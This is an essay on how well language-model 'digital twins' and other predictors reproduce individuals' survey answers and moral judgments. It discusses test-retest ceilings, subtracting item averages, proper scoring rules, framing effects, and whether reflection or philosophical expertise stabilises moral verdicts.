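A *digital twin* is a language model that receives one person's data and answers questions in that person's place. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans who had answered about 500 questions over several weeks. The last of the four rounds repeated 88 questions. Participants saw the same version of each experiment as before, so the retest measures inconsistency in answers to identically worded questions.

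Because many of the questions asked for ratings or numbers, the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of the scale).

By this measure, people reproduced their own answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins were 71.7% accurate, or 88% when normalized by people's own accuracy. Random guessing was 59% accurate.

The twins did much worse when measured by correlation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a piece of misinformation or what they thought of hiring algorithms. For each outcome, the researchers computed the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, which averaged only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, but a model given only demographics scored 74.6%, and one given no personal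 information scored 73.4%.

A predictor can be fairly accurate and still be poor at telling people apart. Suppose three people repeatedly rate how wrong a certain lie is on a seven-point scale. Their stable ratings are 4, 5 and 6, and on any day each person is equally likely to answer one point below their stable rating, exactly on it, or one point above. A predictor that always says 5 is wrong by 0.89 points on average, which makes it 85% accurate. Copying each person's earlier answer is also wrong by 0.89 points on average, because both the earlier and the later answer contain noise. The constant prediction therefore has a normalized accuracy of 100%, although it is the same for everybody. A predictor that used each person's stable rating would be 89% accurate, only four points better than the constant prediction.

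### Subtracting the average

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed the part of the score that comes from predicting the average. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If *z*ₚᵢ is person *p*'s answer to question *i* and *m*ᵢ is the average human answer to that question, the person's deviation is

*d*ₚᵢ = *z*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ.

They subtracted the same average from the model's prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result is the share of the differences between people that the predictions can explain. A predictor that gives everyone the average answer explains none of these differences.

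They applied this test to predictions for four datasets, including the two published by Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues. The others were a survey about the 2016 American election and a set of social science experiments.

| Data | Language model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Deviations explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
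| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

Predicting the average answer was more accurate than the language model every time. In Twin-2K-500, the average answer has a normalized accuracy of 93%, against the twins' 89% in this reanalysis. The models' predictions did contain a very small amount of information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in Peng and colleagues' studies to the wrong people, the explained share fell from 4.4% to almost nothing.

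Human inconsistency was not the main reason the twins explained so little of the variation in people's deviations. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 showed that 61.2% of this variation was stable across the two occasions and 38.8% was noise. No predictor can explain noise, so the ceiling on the explained share was 61.2%, and the twins reached less than a tenth of it.

Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. Of its 61.2 points, 6.4 came from some people generally giving higher answers than others. The other 54.8 came from patterns such as being stricter than average about one thing and more lenient about another. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. They did best where the personal information was relevant. On ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, they recovered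 13.4 points of question-specific signal, compared with 0.4 points on the remaining questions.

The twins' data contained some of the signal that the language model missed. An ordinary regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the deviations in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much as the language model, though the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question. In Peng and colleagues' studies, fine-tuning a language model widened the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the fine-tuned model too often assigned its more varied answers to the wrong people, and the share of question-specific signal that its predictions recovered fell by more than half.

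### Why an earlier answer is not the ceiling

A person's earlier answer includes noise from the day they gave it. In Twin-2K-500, deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612, so an earlier answer explains 0.612², or 37%, of the variation in later ones. Each person's stable response, if known, would explain 61%, and the average of five earlier answers would explain about 54%.

Ahn and colleagues report the same fact in a different form. Predictions from earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable question-specific signal, while the language model's predictions recovered about 10%. The 58% shows that a predictor with the right information can get at least that far. It is not an upper limit, and exceeding it would not require any mysterious knowledge of people.

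A model has already exceeded people's own consistency in judging faces. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) used data from 1,682 people who had arranged photographs of faces on a screen by how similar an impression they made. Given some of a person's arrangements, a model predicted the distances between faces in that person's other arrangements with a correlation of 0.338. Two halves of the person's own earlier trials had a correlation of only 0.309. If the trials being predicted were about as reliable, the ceiling was about √0.309, or 0.56, so the model was still far from the limit. Most of its accuracy again came from the average, since the typical person's distances alone gave a correlation of 0.295.

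### Better results on attitudes

The twins' results do not carry over directly to Park and colleagues' predictions. Claude beat the most common answer by 13.5 points when given both the interview and the survey answers, whereas the models that Ahn and colleagues tested did not beat the average.

A comparison across people supports the same conclusion. For questions with an ordered scale, Park and colleagues estimated a *latent* correlation, which treats each answer as a coarse reading of an underlying attitude. It was 0.64 between Claude's predictions and people's answers, and 0.76 between people's own answers on the two occasions. Claude's predictions therefore explained about 41% of the variation between people, when the most any predictor could explain was about 76%. Latent correlations tend to be higher than ordinary ones, so the 41% is not strictly comparable with the twins' 5%, but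 that alone cannot account for so large a difference.

The questions are probably part of the reason. Attitudes to one social issue are good predictors of attitudes to another, while a personality test is little help in predicting how someone will respond to a puzzle about probabilities. The models also differ. The twins in Twin-2K-500 ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a much older and smaller model than Claude Opus 5.5. When Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, another older model, with Claude, accuracy with both sources of information rose from 68.3% to 72.8%. But a newer model does not always help. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained no more of the deviations than GPT-4.1.

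### Group averages

The best-known figure for predicting moral judgment is much higher than any of these. In 2023, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The model is long obsolete, and the correlation doesn't measure how well it predicted individuals' ratings.

The limit is much higher for group averages than for individual ratings, because averaging removes most of the effect of people's inconsistency and lasting disagreements. Suppose ratings of one scenario vary between people as much as average ratings vary between scenarios. A predictor that gave the true population average for every scenario would correlate at 0.995 with the average ratings of 100 people, but at only 0.71 with a typical individual's ratings. A high correlation is also easier to reach when the scenarios range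 from harmless acts to atrocities, because nearly everyone agrees which are worse.

The same contrast appears within Peng and colleagues' studies. The twins' average answers correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers across questions, but the correlation across people on a single question averaged 0.20.

A predictor can match people's average judgments and still be wrong about how people judge. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five language models and two groups of people about a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across these versions in the same order as people did. But they described the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people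 did, and in four of the five models, competitive motives were less closely related to the judgment of character than they were in people. A predictor that ranks cases correctly for different reasons than people do may be wrong about a new case where those reasons matter.

### How much of this concerns moral questions?

Little of the evidence on individuals concerns moral judgment. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 mostly test well-known reasoning biases and willingness to pay for products. A few come close to moral judgment, such as the disease problem and a question about whether a doctor was right to operate. People judged the operation more favourably when told it had succeeded, but their digital twins approved of it equally whether or not it had.

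The General Social Survey includes questions about abortion and sexual morality. Park and colleagues grouped these with questions about other social attitudes and found that the group was among the hardest to predict from an interview. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for social and moral attitudes, compared with 0.46 for facts and behaviour. A person's answers to other attitude questions predicted these attitudes better than the interview did. But the survey asks for general opinions, and someone's opinion of abortion in general doesn't determine what they will say about a particular patient.

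The economic games involve actual choices about how to treat others, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not help Claude predict these choices. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice, while people reproduced their own choices with an error of 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that people may express values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

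Some research addresses individual moral judgments more directly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models read 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney and predict that person's next 20, for 132 people. This is the right kind of task, but the cases were randomly generated, so the data contain no repeated answers from which to estimate a ceiling. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) models how individuals differ when they classify the moral content of texts, which is a different task from deciding what someone ought to do. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), adding people's decision-making style, sex and nationality to statistical models of everyday moral judgments barely improved the fit. This is to be expected if moral judgments resemble the answers in Twin-2K-500, where general tendencies accounted for only a small part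 of the stable differences between people.

The personal models of kidney choices are still the closest to a full test, because the same people also answered repeated pairs. The models' initial error rates were not far above the rates at which people departed from their own usual answers. The two rates were measured on different pairs of patients, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the error is due to the model. Still, the results suggest that a model trained on someone's own moral choices may have much less room for improvement than a twin built from a personality test.

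### Whose error is larger?

Raw accuracy doesn't show how close the fine-tuned model comes to the limit on the survey questions. The model got 24.8% of answers wrong. The accuracy ceiling is between 79.5% and 89%, so human inconsistency made 11 to 20.5 of those percentage points unavoidable, or 44% to 83% of the model's errors.

The variation between people shows more clearly how close predictors come to the limit. In Twin-2K-500, the twins left about 95% of this variation unexplained, of which 39 points were noise and 56 were stable signal they missed. On Park and colleagues' ordered questions, Claude left about 59% unexplained, of which 24 points were noise and 35 were missed signal. Claude explained far more, but in both cases about three-fifths of the unexplained variation was predictable in principle. On these questions, therefore, the predictors' shortcomings, including gaps in the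 information they were given, cause more error than human inconsistency does.

Inconsistency still matters a good deal. Park and colleagues found that the groups whose answers Claude predicted worst, such as people who had not finished high school or had very low incomes, were also the groups whose own answers changed most over two weeks. Without a retest, someone comparing accuracy between groups could mistake the lower accuracy for Claude's failure to understand poorer or less educated people.

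How much a predictor can still improve on verdicts about a particular moral case probably depends on the case, because the ceilings differ so much. A predictor that was right 65% of the time about the surgeon dilemma could still gain at least 23 percentage points, while the same score on the gas leak might already be the best possible.

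## Which answer a predictor should be scored against

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, the average of the two or neither when that person's preferences change. They think it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. Anyone who tests a predictor has to make a similar choice about which answer to score it against.

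Suppose researchers ask Ana many times to judge pushing the switch in the gas leak as either "permissible" or "wrong". Half the time they tell her that pushing it will save five workers, and half the time that pushing it will kill one. Ana says "permissible" 95% of the time with the "save" wording and 45% of the time with the "kill" wording, or 70% overall. But if she spent a quiet evening on the problem with both descriptions in front of her, she would conclude that pushing the switch is wrong.

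| Target | Correct prediction for Ana | Match with her raw answers |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer, wording known | "Permissible" for "save", "wrong" for "kill" | 75% |
| Most frequent answer | "Permissible" | 70% |
| Probability of each answer | 70% "permissible", 30% "wrong" | (not a single verdict) |
| Answer that holds across wordings | None | (no verdict) |
| Considered judgment | "Wrong" | 30% |

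A perfect predictor of Ana's considered judgment would do worse than a coin toss if researchers scored it against her raw answers.

### The next answer

The simplest target is Ana's next answer under conditions stated beforehand, such as the wording, the preceding questions and the time she has to answer. Most published accuracy figures use this target because scoring a prediction against it requires only one new answer per case. The best possible predictor is right about Ana 75% of the time if it is given the wording and 70% if it isn't.

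This is a sensible target for forecasting a survey or testing a theory of how wording affects people, but a bad one when somebody treats the prediction as Ana's view and acts on it. A predictor gets the same credit for predicting her reaction to the word "save" as for predicting her reasons. Whoever writes the question can therefore decide the outcome, because a system that acted on her predicted answer would push the switch under one wording and not under the other.

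### The most frequent answer

Scoring a predictor against Ana's most frequent answer requires several answers to the same case. Even then, the majority of five answers would differ from the answer she gives most often in the long run about one time in six, and the majority of nine about one time in ten. A perfect predictor scores 100% against this target, although it matches only 70% of her individual answers. Someone who says "permissible" 51% of the time also counts the same as someone who says it 99% of the time.

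Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, see two problems with following whichever option a person chooses more often. First, there are many ways to count. Ana's usual answer is "permissible" if the two wordings are equally common, but "wrong" if more than nine questions in ten use the "kill" wording. Second, a person may decide best under a rare condition, for instance if they understand the options only when they are presented in an unusual way. Ana's quiet evening may be such a condition, but it happened once, and her hundreds of hurried answers would outnumber the one she gave then.

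### Models that outperform the judge they copy

Following a person's usual policy can still be better than following their latest answer. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had rated the same 861 patients using only 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

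Goldberg then compared both sets of ratings with the diagnoses and found an average correlation of 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings and 0.31 for the models'. In 86% of cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. When he built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

His explanation is that boredom, tiredness and illness lead a psychologist to rate the same scores differently on different days, whereas a model applies the same weights every time. But a weighted sum can also leave out something valuable, such as a pattern that an expert recognises in a combination of scores. Goldberg's formula for the model's advantage over the judge takes both into account:

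*GR*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²).

Here *R*ₛ is the correlation between the model and the psychologist's ratings, and *R*ₑ is the correlation between the best possible weighted sum and the diagnoses. *G* is the correlation between the model and that best sum, and *C* is the correlation between what the model leaves unexplained in the ratings and what the best sum leaves unexplained in the diagnoses. The first term is the gain from dropping the part of the ratings that a weighted sum cannot reproduce, and the second is the loss if some of that part was insight. With Goldberg's average values (*G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77, *C* = 0.08), the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

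The advantage disappeared when he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of the average correlated with them at 0.33. This fits his explanation, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes also reported results for models with random weights, fixing only whether each feature should count for or against. These results make the finding less flattering to the judges. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

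| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In four of the five studies, random weights did about as well as the judge's own weights or better. Consistency clearly helps, but these results give little reason to think the models had captured any special expertise. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which features to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

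The weights matter more for moral judgment than this suggests. A model of Ana's kidney choices with random weights might be consistent, but the weights would not reflect her priorities. There is also no later diagnosis to check the model against. Goldberg's result therefore shows that removing noise can bring a judge closer to the truth, but it does not show that removing noise brings a moral judge closer to her considered judgment.

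Whether it does depends on her systematic errors, because a model keeps whatever the judge does consistently. Errors that vary between occasions largely cancel out when the weights are fitted to hundreds of ratings. But if a psychologist gives too much weight to one score every time, the model copies the mistake, because the ratings offer no way to tell it apart from the rest of the psychologist's policy. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's point that combining several judges doesn't help with misconceptions they all share. In Ana's case, removing the noise makes matters worse, because a model that always gives her usual answer never matches her considered judgment.

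A simple model may also discard things the person cares about. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a plain weighted sum. For example, a rule might count a patient's drinking only above a certain amount. The researchers argue that a model should capture people's well-considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them. A weighted sum would lose some of the rules along with the noise.

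### The probability of each answer

A predictor can state how likely Ana is to answer "permissible" and how likely she is to answer "wrong", instead of choosing one. Single answers are enough to score such forecasts, provided there are many answers and the scoring rule gives the predictor its best expected score when it reports its actual probabilities.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability of "permissible" and the outcome, which is 1 if Ana says "permissible" and 0 if she says "wrong". Lower is better. A predictor that states 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 when she says "permissible" and 0.7² = 0.49 when she says "wrong". Its average score is

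0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A predictor that gives "permissible" a probability of 1 scores 0 when she says "permissible" and 1 when she says "wrong". She says "wrong" 30% of the time, so the predictor's average score is 0.30. The table compares the Brier score with the plain difference between forecast and outcome, which might seem a more natural measure.

| Stated probability of "permissible" | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
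|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is best at the true probability, while the plain difference keeps improving as the predictor exaggerates. If the true probability is *p* and the predictor states *q*, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term depends only on Ana, and the second is zero only if the predictor gives the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the answer that occurred, is also proper. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily, since a predictor that gives probability 1 to the wrong answer gets an infinitely bad score.

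Even the best possible predictor therefore has an average score above zero. For Ana, the best achievable average is 0.21 without the wording. A predictor given the wording can state 0.95 or 0.45 as appropriate, which lowers the best average to about 0.15.

A forecast of 0.7 may mean that Ana wavers, or that she always gives the same answer and the predictor doesn't know which. If 70 people in a group of 100 always say "permissible" and 30 always say "wrong", a predictor that cannot tell them apart should state 0.7 for each of them, and its squared error will also average 0.21. Asking the question twice distinguishes the two cases. Everyone in this group would repeat their answer, while someone who wavers as Ana does would repeat hers only 58% of the time if the wording varied at random.

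*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used a model to estimate the probability that each of 1,727 Americans would have a self-driving car swerve in each dilemma they judged on the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom such a car should endanger. The paper treated the probability's distance from 0.5 as a measure of certainty and compared it with response times, which are usually longer for close calls. This comparison is a reasonable check on whether the model picks out the difficult dilemmas, but it cannot confirm that someone with a probability of 0.7 would choose to swerve seven times out of ten. Confirming that would require repeated answers from the same person.

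Even a perfectly accurate 0.7 is the chance that Ana *says* the act is permissible, not the chance that she would find it permissible on reflection, which is zero in this example.

### When to abstain

Whether a predictor should give a verdict at all depends on how bad a wrong one would be. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong verdict costs *c* points, and abstaining scores nothing. A predictor that is right with probability *p* expects to earn *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if

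*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a one-point penalty for errors, the predictor should answer if its probability of being correct is above 50%. A four-point penalty raises that threshold to 80%, so a predictor that gives "permissible" a probability between 50% and 80% should abstain instead of giving that answer. Anyone who reports the accuracy of a predictor that can abstain should also report how often it did, because it could reach nearly 100% by answering only the easy cases.

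The reason for the uncertainty matters as much as its size. If the predictor knows too little about Ana, it can ask her more questions. If it has seen her give both answers repeatedly, one more answer obtained in the same way won't help much, and it is more useful to report that the case is unstable for her. She can then think it over, or somebody can apply a rule that was agreed in advance. (When only one kidney is available, doing nothing is a decision too.)

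Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish two kinds of noise. With *response noise*, a person's priorities are fixed but their answers vary when two options are nearly tied. A model that has captured those priorities can identify the unstable cases by how close the options are. With *preference noise*, the priorities vary from one answer to the next, so an option that looks like a clear winner may lose on another occasion, and closeness alone would miss some of these cases.

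The distinction also affects how to question people. In the researchers' simulations, a system that chose each question based on earlier answers learned faster than one that chose questions at random, even with response noise. With preference noise, it learned faster only if the noise was small.

### The answer that holds across wordings and orders

Someone acting for Ana might count only the verdicts that don't depend on how the question was put. Bernheim and Rangel worked out a rule of this kind for economic choices. They describe each situation by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, such as the order of the options, which may affect what a person chooses but should be irrelevant to anyone choosing on their behalf. A person *unambiguously* chooses X over Y if they never choose Y when X is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If their choices conflict, the rule leaves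 X and Y unranked.

The rule assumes that the person chooses something in every situation, and that every finite set of options comes up in at least one situation that counts. Together, these assumptions prevent the ranking from being circular. Suppose somebody unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three were on offer, A would rule out B, B would rule out C, and C would rule out A, leaving nothing to choose, which contradicts the first assumption. The kidney studies offered only two patients at a time, so they don't satisfy the second assumption, and a ranking based on them could be circular.

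Bernheim and Rangel also prove that if a person picks an option in any situation that counts, their rule never ranks an alternative available at the time unambiguously above it. Any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which conditions are ancillary and which situations count. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make while misperceiving their options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't mean they want to be run over. It would also be reasonable to exclude an answer about the gas leak from someone who thought the smaller room was empty.

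They don't think asking the person can settle which of the remaining choices to trust. Ana could say which wording she considers fairer, but that would be another choice, also made under some condition. We would need a reason to trust it over her other choices, and asking her for that reason would raise the same question again.

Applied literally, the rule yields no verdict for Ana, because she has given both answers to both wordings. It would yield none even if she had said "permissible" 999 times out of 1,000. A looser version would use her most frequent answer to each wording, provided the two agree. This still yields no verdict for Ana, who usually answers "permissible" to one wording and "wrong" to the other, but it would for someone who said "permissible" 95% of the time to one and 75% to the other.

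A predictor can be scored against the verdict that a person gives in every wording and order, which requires several answers from each person for each combination. A perfect predictor would output that verdict, or indicate that there is none. There will often be none in the very cases where someone needs guidance. Testing more wordings makes this more likely, because a new wording can only add disagreement.

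### Estimating preferences from one answer each

Researchers often have each person's answer to only one version of a question. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how such data can still be used to infer the preferences of people whose choices don't depend on the frame.

They give the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% agree. If they have to opt out, 65% let the company use their data. Suppose making an option the default never leads anyone to switch away from it. Then the 40% who agree when refusal is the default would agree under either policy, and the 35% who refuse when agreement is the default would refuse under either. These two groups make up the 75% of customers whose choices are consistent. Of these, 40/75, or 53%, prefer to share their data.

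In general, if a share *a* chooses an option in the frame that discourages it and a share *b* in the frame that encourages it, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

*a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain option under one wording and 22% under the other. The formula implies that half of the people would choose the same option under both wordings, and that 44% of that half prefer the certain one.

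The method rests on four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change which option a person really prefers. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect.
2. Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose. Random assignment takes care of this.
3. People who would choose the same option in every frame do prefer that option.
4. The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction.

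The fourth assumption is doubtful for moral questions because some people may approve of an act only in the version that mentions deaths. If it is false, the estimate is too close to 50%, and the share of consistent people who prefer the certain option in the disease problem would be 44% or less.

The method also doesn't show what inconsistent people prefer. Goldin and Reck applied it to an American company's pension plan, which 49.1% of employees joined when they had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. These rates imply that 63.2% of employees are consistent and that 77.7% of those prefer to join. An estimated 71% of the inconsistent employees prefer to join if they have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar age, sex, race and pay. The estimate was 56% under a model in which people follow the default when they have little at stake.

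Researchers can learn more by making people less sensitive to the frame, for instance by easing time pressure, and seeing what those who become consistent choose. But this works only if the extra time doesn't change their preferences, and on moral questions it may well change them.

The third assumption causes more serious trouble. Suppose everyone in a survey resembles Ana, so that 95% say "permissible" in the "save" wording and 45% do in the "kill" wording. The formula then implies that half of the people are consistent and that 90% of these consider the act permissible. But nobody gives steady answers, and everyone would conclude on reflection that the act is wrong. The error arises because wavering people can look consistent when each answers only once. As Goldin and Reck acknowledge, the method also doesn't detect a bias that acts in every frame, so the bias remains in the results, just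 as a judge's systematic errors remain in Goldberg's models.

### The verdict endorsed on reflection

The last target is Ana's considered judgment, her verdict of "wrong" after reflection. To score a predictor against it, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as good conditions for reflection. They might give people the facts, both wordings side by side, the best arguments for each verdict and plenty of time, then record their verdicts. Researchers could give the predictor people's ordinary answers, but not the reflective verdicts used to test it.

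A perfect predictor would match all of Ana's reflective verdicts but only 30% of her raw answers. A predictor that matches 30% of her raw answers might be predicting her considered judgment correctly, but it could also get that score because its programmer mixed up the labels. Only comparing its predictions with her reflective verdicts can distinguish the two cases.

Judgments that people make after considering arguments are expensive to collect, and whoever selects the arguments can influence the result. Even asking people to explain themselves may change their views. In 20 interviews about kidney patients, four people changed their opinions during the discussion and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. It is unclear whether longer reflection would settle such judgments.

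Despite these problems, considered judgment is the best target for a system that acts on Ana's behalf, because a system could predict the other four perfectly without finding out what she would endorse. A survey forecaster doesn't need her considered judgment and should use the probability of each answer. A system acting for her needs that probability too. If what she usually says differs greatly from what the system predicts she would conclude, it has good reason to ask her to think the case over before acting.

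### Can anyone test it?

A predictor can be tested on the verdict Ana gives at the end of her evening, as well as on her next answer, if its prediction is recorded beforehand. This test is slower and more expensive than an ordinary survey but works in the same way. It cannot establish that the evening was good enough for the verdict to count as her considered judgment, which nobody observes directly. The other targets also involve some inference. Nobody observes a probability of 0.7 either, and researchers who estimate it from a limited number of answers have to assume that Ana's odds stayed the same throughout.

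The objection does apply to any system that nobody has tested on reflective verdicts. Its developer could excuse every wrong prediction by claiming that the person would agree with it after more thought. Setting the reflection procedure and recording the predictions before anyone starts reflecting would rule out this excuse. Bernheim and Rangel set a similar rule for economists. Economists may use evidence from psychology or neuroscience to disqualify some of a person's choices, but outside extreme cases such as dementia, they must still base their conclusions on choices the person made.

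Predicting considered judgments with 100% accuracy is a meaningful aim, even though people are inconsistent. Ana's wavering limits how often anyone can predict her next answer, but not how often they can predict a verdict she would reach every time she thought the matter through. A sceptic might also object that people are too inconsistent for anyone to be right about them every time, but this confuses the two targets.

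If a person who spent an evening reflecting on a case would conclude "wrong" only nine times out of ten, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy for that case would be 90%. Researchers could estimate this ceiling by having people reflect on the same case twice, some time apart.

The sceptic has a stronger case where two equally good ways of reflecting would lead the same person to opposite verdicts. There may then be no correct verdict to predict. A predictor with 100% accuracy would give the right verdict where the person has one and answer "none" where she doesn't. To score the "none" answers, researchers need a way to identify these cases, and one evening of reflection per person can't provide it.

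## Whether reflection makes judgments stable

If Ana's verdict on the gas leak varies because she answers hastily or without paying attention, an evening of reflection should remove most of the variation. Her considered judgment would then be more stable than her quick answers and could be predicted more accurately. But reflection might instead leave her as changeable as before, so that a second evening could easily end in the opposite verdict. Or she might settle firmly on "permissible" if she first read that the switch saves five workers, but on "wrong" if she first read that it kills one.

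Reflection could plausibly remove the variation, because few of the changes in retest studies seem to have been made for a reason. However, rushing did not explain people's inconsistent choices between kidney patients.

### Do philosophers do better?

Most experiments on order and wording use people with no training in ethics. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, some philosophers responded with the *expertise defence*, which holds that evidence about untrained people doesn't show that experts' judgments are just as easy to sway. Experts also make a good test of reflection, because a philosopher may have thought about the trolley dilemmas for years, which experimenters can't ask participants to do.

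In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics pairs of cases in different orders. Some pairs came from the trolley dilemmas. Others compared drunk driving that kills someone with drunk driving that happens to harm nobody, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one. The order of the cases changed judgments by about the same amount in all three groups.

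The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. It would explain why pushing the man in Footbridge seems worse than turning the trolley in Switch. Of the philosophers who judged Switch first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged Footbridge first. This is probably because people who start with Footbridge tend to treat the two cases alike, and then reject a principle that would distinguish them.

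Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to remove these effects in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Footbridge or a version in which a lever drops the man through a trap door. The researchers asked a random half to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and showed this half the question only after a 15-second delay.

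The order effects remained. On a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, people rated turning the trolley 3.2 on average when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. The average rating for the trap-door case moved the other way, from 4.8 to 4.3, so earlier cases can make people more lenient as well as stricter. The table shows how many people gave both of their cases the same rating.

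| Who judged which cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Switch and Footbridge | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Switch and trap door | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' larger shift may be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that they did better. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on these cases did no better either, and neither did the 40% who said they already had a stable opinion about them. People's belief that their view is settled may therefore be poor evidence that it is.

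Wording mattered just as much. In variants of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when the options mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

The instructions to reflect roughly doubled median response times, to 98 seconds for the first trolley case, and reduced the share of people who rated both cases alike from 54% to 39%. But the order of the cases influenced people's answers about as much as before, and so did the wording of the disease problem.

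This is strong evidence against a large benefit from brief reflection, but only weak evidence against a small one. Given the sensitivity Schwitzgebel and Cushman report, they would almost certainly have noticed if the instructions had reduced an order effect from 32 percentage points to 12, but would probably have missed a reduction of a third. A minute and a half is also much shorter than Ana's evening. The philosophers' years of study are a better substitute for that evening, although someone can study a dilemma for years without asking how the order of the cases affects their judgment.

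The effect on principles did not recur in this experiment. Philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect 59% of the time after starting with Switch and 62% after starting with the other case. However, only 66 of them were both unfamiliar with research of this kind and in conditions close to those of the earlier study, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier 16-point gap.

### Showing people their contradictions

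A general instruction to think may do little for people who don't realise that another wording or order would have changed their answers. Economists have tried the more direct method of showing people their own conflicting choices and letting them revise. Nearly all of this research concerns gambles with money.

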